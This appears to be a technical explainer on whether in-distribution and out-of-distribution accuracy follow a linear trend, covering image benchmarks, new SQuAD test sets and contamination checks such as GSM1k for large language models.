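# In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in language tasks and reinforcement learning: where the linear trend holds

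## How the linear trend is measured and what was found for images

Researchers usually judge a machine-learning model by its in-distribution (ID) score, which is its score on test examples held back from training but taken from the same source. In use, a model also has to handle data from other sources, such as photographs from a new camera, questions about a different kind of text, or a game level it was not trained on. A score on data from a source other than the training or fine-tuning data is an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and it is usually lower. When researchers plot one point per model, with ID score on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical axis, and rescale both axes, the points lie very close to a straight line for many image classification tasks. This pattern is called the linear trend.

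Where the trend holds, picking the model with the best ID accuracy also gives the best OOD accuracy. A technique then improves robustness only if it raises OOD accuracy by more than the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy. Most of the early evidence comes from images, and the trend may not hold for question answering, large language models or agents that learn from reward over many steps. Even the image studies contain exceptions.

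### Reproduced test sets and the three parts of a score drop

The first clear cases of the linear trend came from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated reported accuracies. The team built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. A new test set made by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as possible is called a reproduced test set. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 pictures from the same parent collection, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs from a similar upload period and gave crowd workers the original instructions.

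Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, while the ranking of the models hardly moved. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Write $L$ for the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions behind them:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = G_{\text{adapt}} + G_{\text{dist}} + G_{\text{gen}}$$

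The adaptivity gap, $G_{\text{adapt}} = L_S - L_D$, comes from tuning models against the particular examples in $S$, which makes the measured error too low. The distribution gap, $G_{\text{dist}} = L_D - L_{D'}$, is the difference in difficulty between the two sources. The generalization gap, $G_{\text{gen}} = L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, comes from random sampling of the new test set. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way, far too little to explain an 11-point drop.

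Distinguishing the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap requires testing many models. On plain accuracy axes, the fitted line had a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so each percentage point gained on the old test set came with more than one on the new set. If tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images, because they had been tuned more. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method without a deep network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap accounts for most of the drop. They could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images in their candidate pool. The drop can be split the same way for text, as Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift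 on Question Answering Models*, using new test sets for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark.

### Many models, two test sets, one plot

A reproduced test set is a very mild shift, and a line there might say little about harder ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore ran a much wider survey, with more than 3,000 trained models. The procedure has three steps:

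1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the training settings, the amount of data and the random seed.
2. Score each model on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from another.
3. Plot one point per model and look at the pattern.

The model population is the set of models in the plot. In this survey it ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and old and new methods fell on the same line. Training a model for fewer rounds, or on a small random subset of the CIFAR-10 training set, moved it along that line.

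The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of 0.995 across 1,060 models for the shift from CIFAR-10 to its reproduction CIFAR-10.1, and 0.996 across 219 models for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The line also held on shifts not designed to be mild. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, $R^2$ was 0.984, even with the OOD score taken from the worst-performing region of the world.

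A high $R^2$ can be misleading. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting OOD performance, includes a case where a few models with accuracy below 40% produced a high $R^2$ even though the method ranked the models poorly. $R^2$ can also be equally high whether the line slopes up or down. A rank correlation is a useful second check because it measures only how well the two scores agree on the order of the models.

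### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so equal steps in accuracy do not mean equal progress: going from 95% to 97% removes two fifths of the errors, while going from 50% to 52% removes one in twenty-five. The probit scale deals with this by plotting accuracy $p$ at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the axis near 0 and 1. The logit scale, which uses $\log(p/(1-p))$, does nearly the same. A linear trend on the probit scale has the form

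$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = \text{slope} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + \text{offset}$$

Take a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, values picked for easy arithmetic. Three models on this line look like this:

| ID accuracy | Probit value | Minus 0.5 | OOD accuracy | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 points |

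The line is fixed, and the raw gap shrinks because both accuracies approach the same ceiling. Comparing only the raw gaps would therefore make the third model look twice as robust as the first when it is not. The ceiling alone can also produce a raw slope above 1. Between the first row and the last, OOD accuracy rises 24 points while ID accuracy rises 15, a raw slope of 1.6, which is close to the 1.69 that Recht and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

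How much the choice of scale matters depends on the spread of accuracies. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.98 on plain axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit or logit axes. There is also no strong reason to think that the probit curve is the true one. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), two straight line segments on plain axes fit 66 ImageNet models with an $R^2$ of 0.997, within 0.0004 of the probit fit. It is probably safest to treat the scale as a convenient way to straighten the data.

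### Effective robustness

Once a line exists, the distance above it becomes a quantity of interest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, named this distance effective robustness and defined it as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the baseline line predicts from a model's ID accuracy. They fitted the baseline on logit axes to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and then measured the rest of their 204 models against it. In the worked example, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 82% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about 4 points, because the line predicts 78%.

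Most proposed robustness methods left models on the line under natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this did not help reliably. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it. Newer results still have to be corrected for ID accuracy. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), an image benchmark with gradually increasing disturbances, larger models lost less accuracy under shift, but this advantage disappeared when ID accuracy was held fixed. In one model family, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy after this correction was −0.36.

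A bad model can also have high effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier with random guessing produces a model above the line. If a ten-class model has 90% ID and 78% OOD accuracy, replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers these to 50% and about 44%. The line from the worked example predicts only 31% OOD accuracy for a model at 50% ID, so the mixed model has 13 points of effective robustness even though it is less accurate on both distributions. To guard against this, Taori and colleagues use a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy caused by an intervention. Here it is −34 points. The problem also occurs in practice. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image had an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

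### The correlation property depends on the models

Miller and colleagues state the trend formally as the correlation property. A pair of distributions $D$ and $D'$ and a family of models $\mathcal{M}$ have it, with tolerance $\alpha$, if there is an increasing function $\gamma$ (a probit line, for instance) such that

$$\left|\gamma(\text{acc}_D(f)) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)\right| \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

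The definition includes the model family $\mathcal{M}$, so whether a shift has a linear trend depends on which models are considered. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to models trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the ID training set alone. For these models, they expect the property to hold within one percentage point on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1.

Models trained on different data can fall on a different line. ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10 follow a separate trend, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) likewise fits separate lines to models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M, another image collection. A model's effective robustness therefore depends on which group of models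 is used to fit the baseline. This matters for language models because they seldom share one training set.

The severity of the shift also changes the line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a baseline for the average of several ImageNet shifts, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 on logit axes. On this line, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has about 39% accuracy on the shifted sets. The correlation is still 0.99, so accuracy can drop a lot even when models fall very close to the line.

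### Where the line breaks for images

Camelyon17 is the best-known exception. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.40, and models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs per model did not strengthen the correlation, but altering the colours of training images to imitate differences between hospitals raised $R^2$ to 0.77. The test set may be partly responsible, since its patches come from only ten slides and resemble one another. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, $R^2$ rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct test images grew.

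Camelyon17 is a less clear exception than it first appeared. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 944 models on the dataset and found a correlation of 0.99 for one unseen hospital and 0.80 for another (0.98 and 0.64 when squared, to compare with $R^2$). The rank correlations were lower, at 0.81 and 0.48. Whether Camelyon17 follows the linear trend therefore depends on which models and which hospital are plotted. The estimate also took about 610 models to become stable by their criterion, which is that adding one more model should change the correlation by less than 1%.

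Random noise is a cleaner case because there is a theory to test. Miller and colleagues propose a model with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points in many dimensions, and a shift that rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction unrelated to the classifier. In this model, linear classifiers fall close to a probit line, and the deviations shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The theory predicts a weaker linear trend when a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Isotropic Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, changes the shape of the distribution of natural images, and the linear fit on CIFAR-10 with this noise had an $R^2$ of 0.44. The $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

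The third exception involves pretraining (earlier training on other data). In iWildCam, models identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the OOD photographs come from cameras that are new to the model. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on iWildCam followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The $R^2$ was 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. But on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, fine-tuned models stayed on the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet makes models tolerant of different camera angles in a way that training on iWildCam's own photographs cannot, though they did not test this.

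In an older version of iWildCam, a faulty ID score hid the trend. The training and ID test sets contained photographs from the same bursts, so the training data included near-copies of test images. The fine-tuned models clustered at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely, which made the plot almost vertical.

The way a test set is selected can also bend the line. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored near chance, and stronger ones improved steeply, so the plot bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

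Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. A model that relies on a shortcut should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, which would tilt the line downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this downward pattern in real data and warned that researchers who select models by ID score will never see the best OOD models in these cases. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the relation stayed curved even on probit axes for datasets with shortcuts, but was linear for datasets without them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular OOD benchmarks show the linear trend because their shifts don't disrupt harmful shortcuts.

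A strong positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. In the study that revisited Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues searched OOD test sets for subsets on which models that do better ID do worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85 over all 71,433 OOD images and −0.83 over a selected 50,000 of them. Because the search was designed to find reversals, finding some is less surprising than finding them in most of a test set. Random subsets of the same size kept the upward trend. In a text dataset of online comments that models must label as toxic or not, the correlation was 0.98 over all 52,823 OOD comments and −0.96 over a selected 25,000.

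## New SQuAD test sets scored on the original leaderboard models

Some of the clearest early evidence on the linear trend in text comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading-comprehension benchmark released in 2016. In a 2020 study, Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for it and reran more than 100 models from its public leaderboard. On each new set, the models' scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against their original scores. The models are old, but the design is still useful because it changes the source of the text and holds almost everything else constant.

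### F1 and exact match

In extractive question answering, a model must answer a question with a stretch of words copied from a given passage. In one passage from the new test sets, taken from a New York Times article, a man says of his family, "We could almost field a full baseball team." One question is which sport the family could fill a team for, and the reference answer is "baseball".

Suppose a model answers "a full baseball team". The scoring script ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so three words remain. One of the three is in the reference answer, which gives a precision of 1/3. The answer also contains every word of the reference, which gives a recall of 1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

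$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

The same answer gets an exact-match score of 0 because its remaining words differ from the reference. When a question has several reference answers from different people, the script keeps the best score. If another person had written "baseball team", the F1 would be 0.8. A model's score on a test set is its average over all questions, usually given out of 100. F1 isn't strictly an accuracy because it gives partial credit.

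### Repeating the procedure on four kinds of text

SQuAD was a good place to look for overfitting because research groups had competed on the same hidden test set of 9,533 questions for almost four years. By 2020, the best F1 scores were more than 40 points above the 2016 baseline. Groups submitted their models through CodaLab, a platform that stores each submission's weights, settings and software environment, so Miller and colleagues could run every model unchanged.

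The new Wikipedia test set uses 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that the original team used, excluding any in SQuAD's training or development data. The text is from around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared, and was split into paragraphs with the original code. Three more test sets were built the same way from New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, with passages sampled to match SQuAD's lengths in characters.

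Crowd workers saw the original instructions and interface and were paid the original hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. One worker wrote and answered up to five questions about a paragraph, and at least two others answered the same questions. However, the platform that the SQuAD team had used to manage its workers no longer existed, and each worker now handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The new Wikipedia set also serves as a check on these changes, since a large effect would have lowered scores there too.

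The results on plain F1 axes were as follows, with the probit fits in the last two columns:

| New test set | Questions | Slope | R² | Mean model drop | Mean human drop | Probit slope | Probit R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
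| Amazon | 9,885 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### Why the Wikipedia line counts against overfitting

The new Wikipedia test set is meant to isolate one of the three parts of a score drop, the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models against particular test questions. Its text comes from the same source as the original test set's, so the distribution gap should be close to zero. Random sampling also contributes little, because the 95% confidence interval on a model's new score is only about 0.6 points either way.

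By the same reasoning as for images, overfitting would make the latest models' gains smaller on the new questions than on the old ones, and the points would bend away from a straight line at the top. Miller and colleagues found no such bend. The model that scored best on the old questions also scored best on the new ones, and 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their old result.

The slope of 0.92 is slightly below 1, which overfitting could explain, but it seems more likely that the new set contains somewhat more flawed or ambiguous questions. Such questions lower scores most for whoever would otherwise have answered them correctly. XLNet, the top model on the old test set, lost 2.7 points, while an implementation of the 2016 model BiDAF lost 0.7, and a few of the weakest models did slightly better on the new set. Human readers also lost 2.7 points, though they had not tuned anything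 to the old test. Filtering out malformed questions and answers by hand raised model scores by 0.86 points on average, more than half of the mean drop. Part of that gain may come from the filter itself, because it automatically kept questions on which all three workers agreed, and these tend to be easier.

A similar comparison covers SQuAD's development set, whose answers have been public from the start. Scores on it closely match scores on the original test set, with a slope of 0.97, even though developers constantly check their models against the development set, which should make it more exposed to overfitting. The exceptions are three models that their developer had trained directly on the development set. The method can therefore reveal a model that has learned its test questions, at least when the overfitting is that blatant.

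### The drop on newspapers, Reddit and Amazon

Every model lost points when the text came from a new source, and the size of the loss depended mostly on the source. BERT-Large, a widely used model from 2018, lost 2.1 points on the New York Times test set, 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. Models' original scores still predicted their new scores well. On Amazon, the model ranked 2nd on the original test set stayed 2nd, and a BiDAF model ranked 93rd fell only to 95th.

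The slope of 1.36 on Amazon could suggest that better models were also closing the robustness gap, since each extra point on SQuAD came with more than a point on Amazon. Most of this is the ceiling effect described for images. The next table gives the F1 scores of four models and the human readers, with the drop computed both in points and on the probit scale:

| | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
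|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

From the weakest of these models to the strongest, the drop in points shrinks by more than half, while the drop on the probit scale hardly changes. Other submissions scatter more widely, but the fit over all models shows the same pattern. On the Amazon set, the slope on probit axes is 0.95, and $R^2$ rises from 0.89 on plain axes to 0.94 on probit axes. Over several years of progress, models improved but stayed close to the same line. On the New York Times set, where the drops are small, probit axes don't improve the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 compared with 0.97 on plain axes.

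The mean drops call for more caution than the linear fits. The paper reports means of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points for the same three shifts, but an abstract of the July 2020 conference talk (SlidesLive, 2020) gives 3.0, 12.6 and 14.0. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a mean drop depends on the mix of models, because weaker models lose more points. The mix also varied between test sets, since some submissions would not run on all of them. The paper's full results list 96 models for Reddit and 112 for Amazon.

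Exact match shows the same pattern with larger losses: 4.6 points on the new Wikipedia set, 5.75 on the New York Times, 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. The $R^2$ of the linear fit stays at 0.99 for Wikipedia but falls to between 0.82 and 0.85 on the other three sets. This is probably to be expected, since exact match treats one extra word the same as a completely wrong answer.

### Three human readers

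A drop shared by all models could mean that the new questions are bad. Reddit posts are informal and sometimes hard to follow, and workers may have disagreed about the right answers. Miller and colleagues needed a human score to rule this out. Crowd workers had no feedback and didn't know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes, so three of the researchers took the test themselves. Each practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers, and the group then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the original development set.

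Humans averaged 95.1 F1 on the original questions, the same as XLNet's score on the hidden test set. On Amazon, humans averaged 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. On probit axes, the human average falls by 0.24, compared with almost 0.6 for typical models. It is still well above the line, so the ceiling can't account for the difference. Bad questions may explain part of the models' loss but not most of it.

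Changing the source of the text had little effect on human readers' scores. They lost 2.9 points on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, but they also lost 2.7 on the new Wikipedia set, where the source was unchanged, so the change of source accounts for only a few tenths of a point. BERT-Large lost 1.9 points on the new Wikipedia set and 11.9 on Amazon, so the change accounts for 10 points of its loss on Amazon.

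Three people are a small sample, and they had helped to design the study. Their scores fell by an average of 0.1 points on the New York Times, but one reader gained 1.4 points, one gained 0.1 and one lost 1.9, with a confidence interval of about one point either way on each score. The averages are precise enough to show that people outperform models on Reddit and Amazon, where most models are ten or more points behind and the best is about four points behind. They are too imprecise to show whether people do slightly better or worse on newspaper text.

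### Models that left the line

XLNet was the most striking exception. On the New York Times set, its F1 score fell from 95.1 to 84.4 and its F1 rank from 1st to 34th. Its exact-match score fell from 89.9 to 50.9, and its rank on that metric from 1st to 102nd. XLNet-123, a variant on the same leaderboard, fell only from 94.9 to 92.8 F1 and from 89.6 to 86.0 exact match.

On the new Wikipedia set, models with an F1 near 84 had exact-match scores around 73 or 74, roughly ten points lower. On the New York Times set, XLNet's exact-match score was more than 33 points below its F1. A gap that large would be expected if the model usually found the right place in the passage but selected a word or symbol too many or too few. That could come from a formatting problem instead of a failure to understand newspaper text. Miller and colleagues tested one version of this idea by normalising the Unicode characters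 and replacing unusual punctuation with plain equivalents, but the drop remained and they didn't find the cause. Anyone choosing a model by its SQuAD score alone would have chosen XLNet.

A few models were above the line. RQA+IDR scored 71.4 on SQuAD and 59.5 on Amazon, while another model with nearly the same SQuAD score (71.0) reached only 51.7 on Amazon. The lowest-scoring entry, UnsupervisedQA, fell from 54.7 to 45.0, a loss of 9.8 points, while most weak models lost about 20. RQA+IDR and UnsupervisedQA were poor models with high effective robustness, but both were still far behind BERT-Large on Amazon, so the extra robustness was of little practical use.

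The trend was looser on deliberately misleading text. The team also ran the models on AddSent, a 2017 test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that adds a distracting sentence to the end of each passage without changing the correct answer. It tries up to five such sentences and uses the one that lowers the model's score most. $R^2$ was 0.73 on plain axes and 0.82 on probit axes, below the values for all four new test sets. Picking the worst sentence separately for each model could add scatter, but $R^2$ on plain axes was only 0.79 in a version that picks one at random.

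### Attempts to explain the drops

Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for why Reddit posts and product reviews are so much harder for models than newspaper articles, mostly with the same reweighting method. They sorted the original development questions into categories, measured each model's F1 in every category, and computed what the model would score if only the proportions changed. For example, a model that scores 100 on noun-phrase answers and 75 on place names would average 87.5 on an even mix, and its predicted score on a test set with 30% noun phrases and 70% place names would be 82.5.

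The proportions explained very little of the drops. Grouping questions by type of answer, such as numbers, people and adjective phrases, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the mean loss was 14.0. Grouping them by how much the question's grammatical structure differs from that of the sentence containing the answer predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Differences in the number of words or sentences per passage didn't account for the drops either.

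Reweighting by reasoning type predicted almost no change in F1, although the test sets differed in the reasoning they required. The team labelled 192 questions from each set by hand and found that matching the question's wording to the passage required world knowledge in 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Questions that require reasoning across several sentences are unlikely to explain the drops, because they made up 16.7% of both the New York Times and the Amazon samples, while the mean drops on those sets were 3.8 and 17.4 points.

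Removing poorly written questions, another possible cause of the lower scores, did not help. Hand filtering the Amazon set changed the average score by −0.09 points. However, models lost proportionally less on questions where all the workers gave the same answer, which is some evidence that ambiguity or difficulty matters. This doesn't explain what makes a Reddit question ambiguous to a model but not to a person.

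Reweighting assumes that a question of a given type is equally hard in every source, so it can only detect the effect of a change in the mix of question types. If questions about place names are harder to answer in a Reddit post than in an encyclopedia article, the method will miss it. Unfamiliar vocabulary, slang or loosely organised writing could make questions in every category harder. The hand-labelled categories are also small, with only about 16 world-knowledge questions in the SQuAD sample, so their F1 scores are noisy.

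The study narrows the cause to the source text more firmly than a comparison between two existing benchmarks could. Existing benchmarks usually also differ in how workers wrote the questions and what counts as an answer. Human F1, for instance, differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a benchmark built on news articles. The new test sets all used the same instructions, pool of workers and cleaning steps. A product review may still be harder for a model to read, or it may lead people to ask different questions, since workers read the passage before writing them. These four test sets can't separate the two effects.

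### Models trained on several datasets

Nearly all the leaderboard models had learned the task from SQuAD alone, so their results don't show whether more varied training data would raise a model above the line. Miller and colleagues also tested five models from the 2019 shared task on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). Entrants in this competition trained their models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and were judged on twelve others.

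The best of the five, Delphi, was clearly above the line on Reddit and Amazon. SpanBERT, a leaderboard model with almost the same SQuAD score, makes a convenient comparison:

| F1 | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Human average | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

Delphi closed about a third of the gap between SpanBERT and the human readers on Reddit and Amazon, and had the highest score of any model on both sets. Many of the models trained on extra data showed little or no such improvement. One of them, BERT-cased-whole-word, scored 93.4 on SQuAD and 82.9 on Amazon, while a leaderboard BERT model with 93.3 on SQuAD scored 82.5 on Amazon.

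The result is mixed, as it was for images, where training on larger and more varied data helped some models and not others. The five models differ in design as well as in training method, so we can't tell why Delphi did well. A controlled test would train the same model once on one dataset and once on six, with nothing else changed.

### Newer language models on the same questions

The four sets are publicly available through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and researchers have also used them for other purposes. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) generated practice questions from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon passages and trained 7-billion-parameter language models on them. Because the passages are then part of the training data, the scores no longer measure OOD performance, though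 the method is a sensible way to adapt a model to new text.

Scores on the original SQuAD provide little information about the shift. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, a 2025 paper on combining small and large models, reports that Llama 3.1 70B answered 82.7% of SQuAD questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version answered 77.0%. These results can't be added to the 2020 plots because they are accuracies instead of F1 scores and there are no matching scores for the new text.

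There is some evidence that regular patterns persist for language models fine-tuned on SQuAD. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) measures how often pairs of models from the GPT and OPT families give matching answers. Agreement on SQuAD was also linearly related to agreement on each of the new test sets.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, which mainly studies how unwanted behaviour spreads after fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, on 2,048 SQuAD examples. Each run updated only three consecutive layers, and they varied the choice of layers and the learning rate between runs. They then measured F1 on 256 questions from each test set, including the 2020 sets and XQuAD, a version of SQuAD in other languages.

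For each choice of layers and each shifted test set, they fitted a probit line through the runs. Of the 22 fits, 16 had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. The line was steeper when the runs updated early layers, and it almost always became shallower as the updates moved deeper into the network. Two runs that updated different layers could therefore have the same SQuAD score but different expected scores on Reddit text. The models are also much less varied than those on the leaderboard, since all of them are versions of one base model, and with 256 questions per set, each score has a sampling error of a few points. The result supports a linear trend within one model's fine-tuning runs, but leaves open whether current models from different developers would fall on one line.

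## Rewritten and newly collected tests for large language models

Miller and colleagues knew which questions were in-distribution for their SQuAD models because nearly all the models were trained on the same dataset. No one can identify in-distribution questions this way for a large language model, because developers train it on much of the public web and on other data they seldom disclose, instead of on one known dataset. Researchers therefore compare scores on an original test, which may have been in the training data, with scores on a new test that almost certainly was not. Across many models, the two scores still lie close to a line. Some models fall several points below it, and one likely cause is contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data.

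### How contamination moves a model off the line

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports that one filtered web corpus contains 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These matches make a high score harder to interpret, though they don't prove that a model trained on the corpus remembers the answers.

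Contamination and distribution shift look different on a plot of many models. A shift makes the questions harder for every model, by an amount that depends mostly on how good the model is, so the points stay on a line. Contamination raises the original-test scores of models that were trained on the questions but does not change their scores on the new test. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem and has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the original test. It scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 73% on the original test and 70% on the new one. This moves it three percentage points to the right on the plot, which puts it below a line fitted to uncontaminated models.

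If every model had memorised the same tenth of the test, the points would all move right and would still form a straight line:

$$\text{original score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \text{new score}$$

Researchers can't use a plot of the models' accuracy to distinguish this case from a slightly harder new test. They need results from solvers who have seen neither test, such as people or models older than the benchmark.

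### GSM1k, a reproduction of an arithmetic test

GSM8K is a benchmark of school word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNet reproduction and built a new version called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of about the same difficulty, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the magnitudes of the answers to those in GSM8K.

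The new problems seem to be about as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K, also scored about the same on both tests, though this is weak evidence for GPT-2, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

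In the full results for 63 models, the mean drop was 2.1 points. The largest drop was 8.0 points, and one model gained 3.8. A straight line fitted to the models' paired scores on linear axes has a slope of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.99, and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Some of that scatter is sampling error, since the standard error of a single model's drop is up to 2 points.

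The rest of the scatter partly follows model family. The next table shows the average drop for each family, with negative numbers for families that did better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues ran every model twice, once with a prompt containing five solved examples from GSM8K's training set and once with a prompt containing examples from elsewhere.

| Family | Models | Mean drop with GSM8K examples | Mean drop with other examples |
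|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The strongest models of mid-2024 had almost no gap. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9% and Mistral Large from 85.3% to 85.4%. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. Models with large gaps could also do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the new problems.

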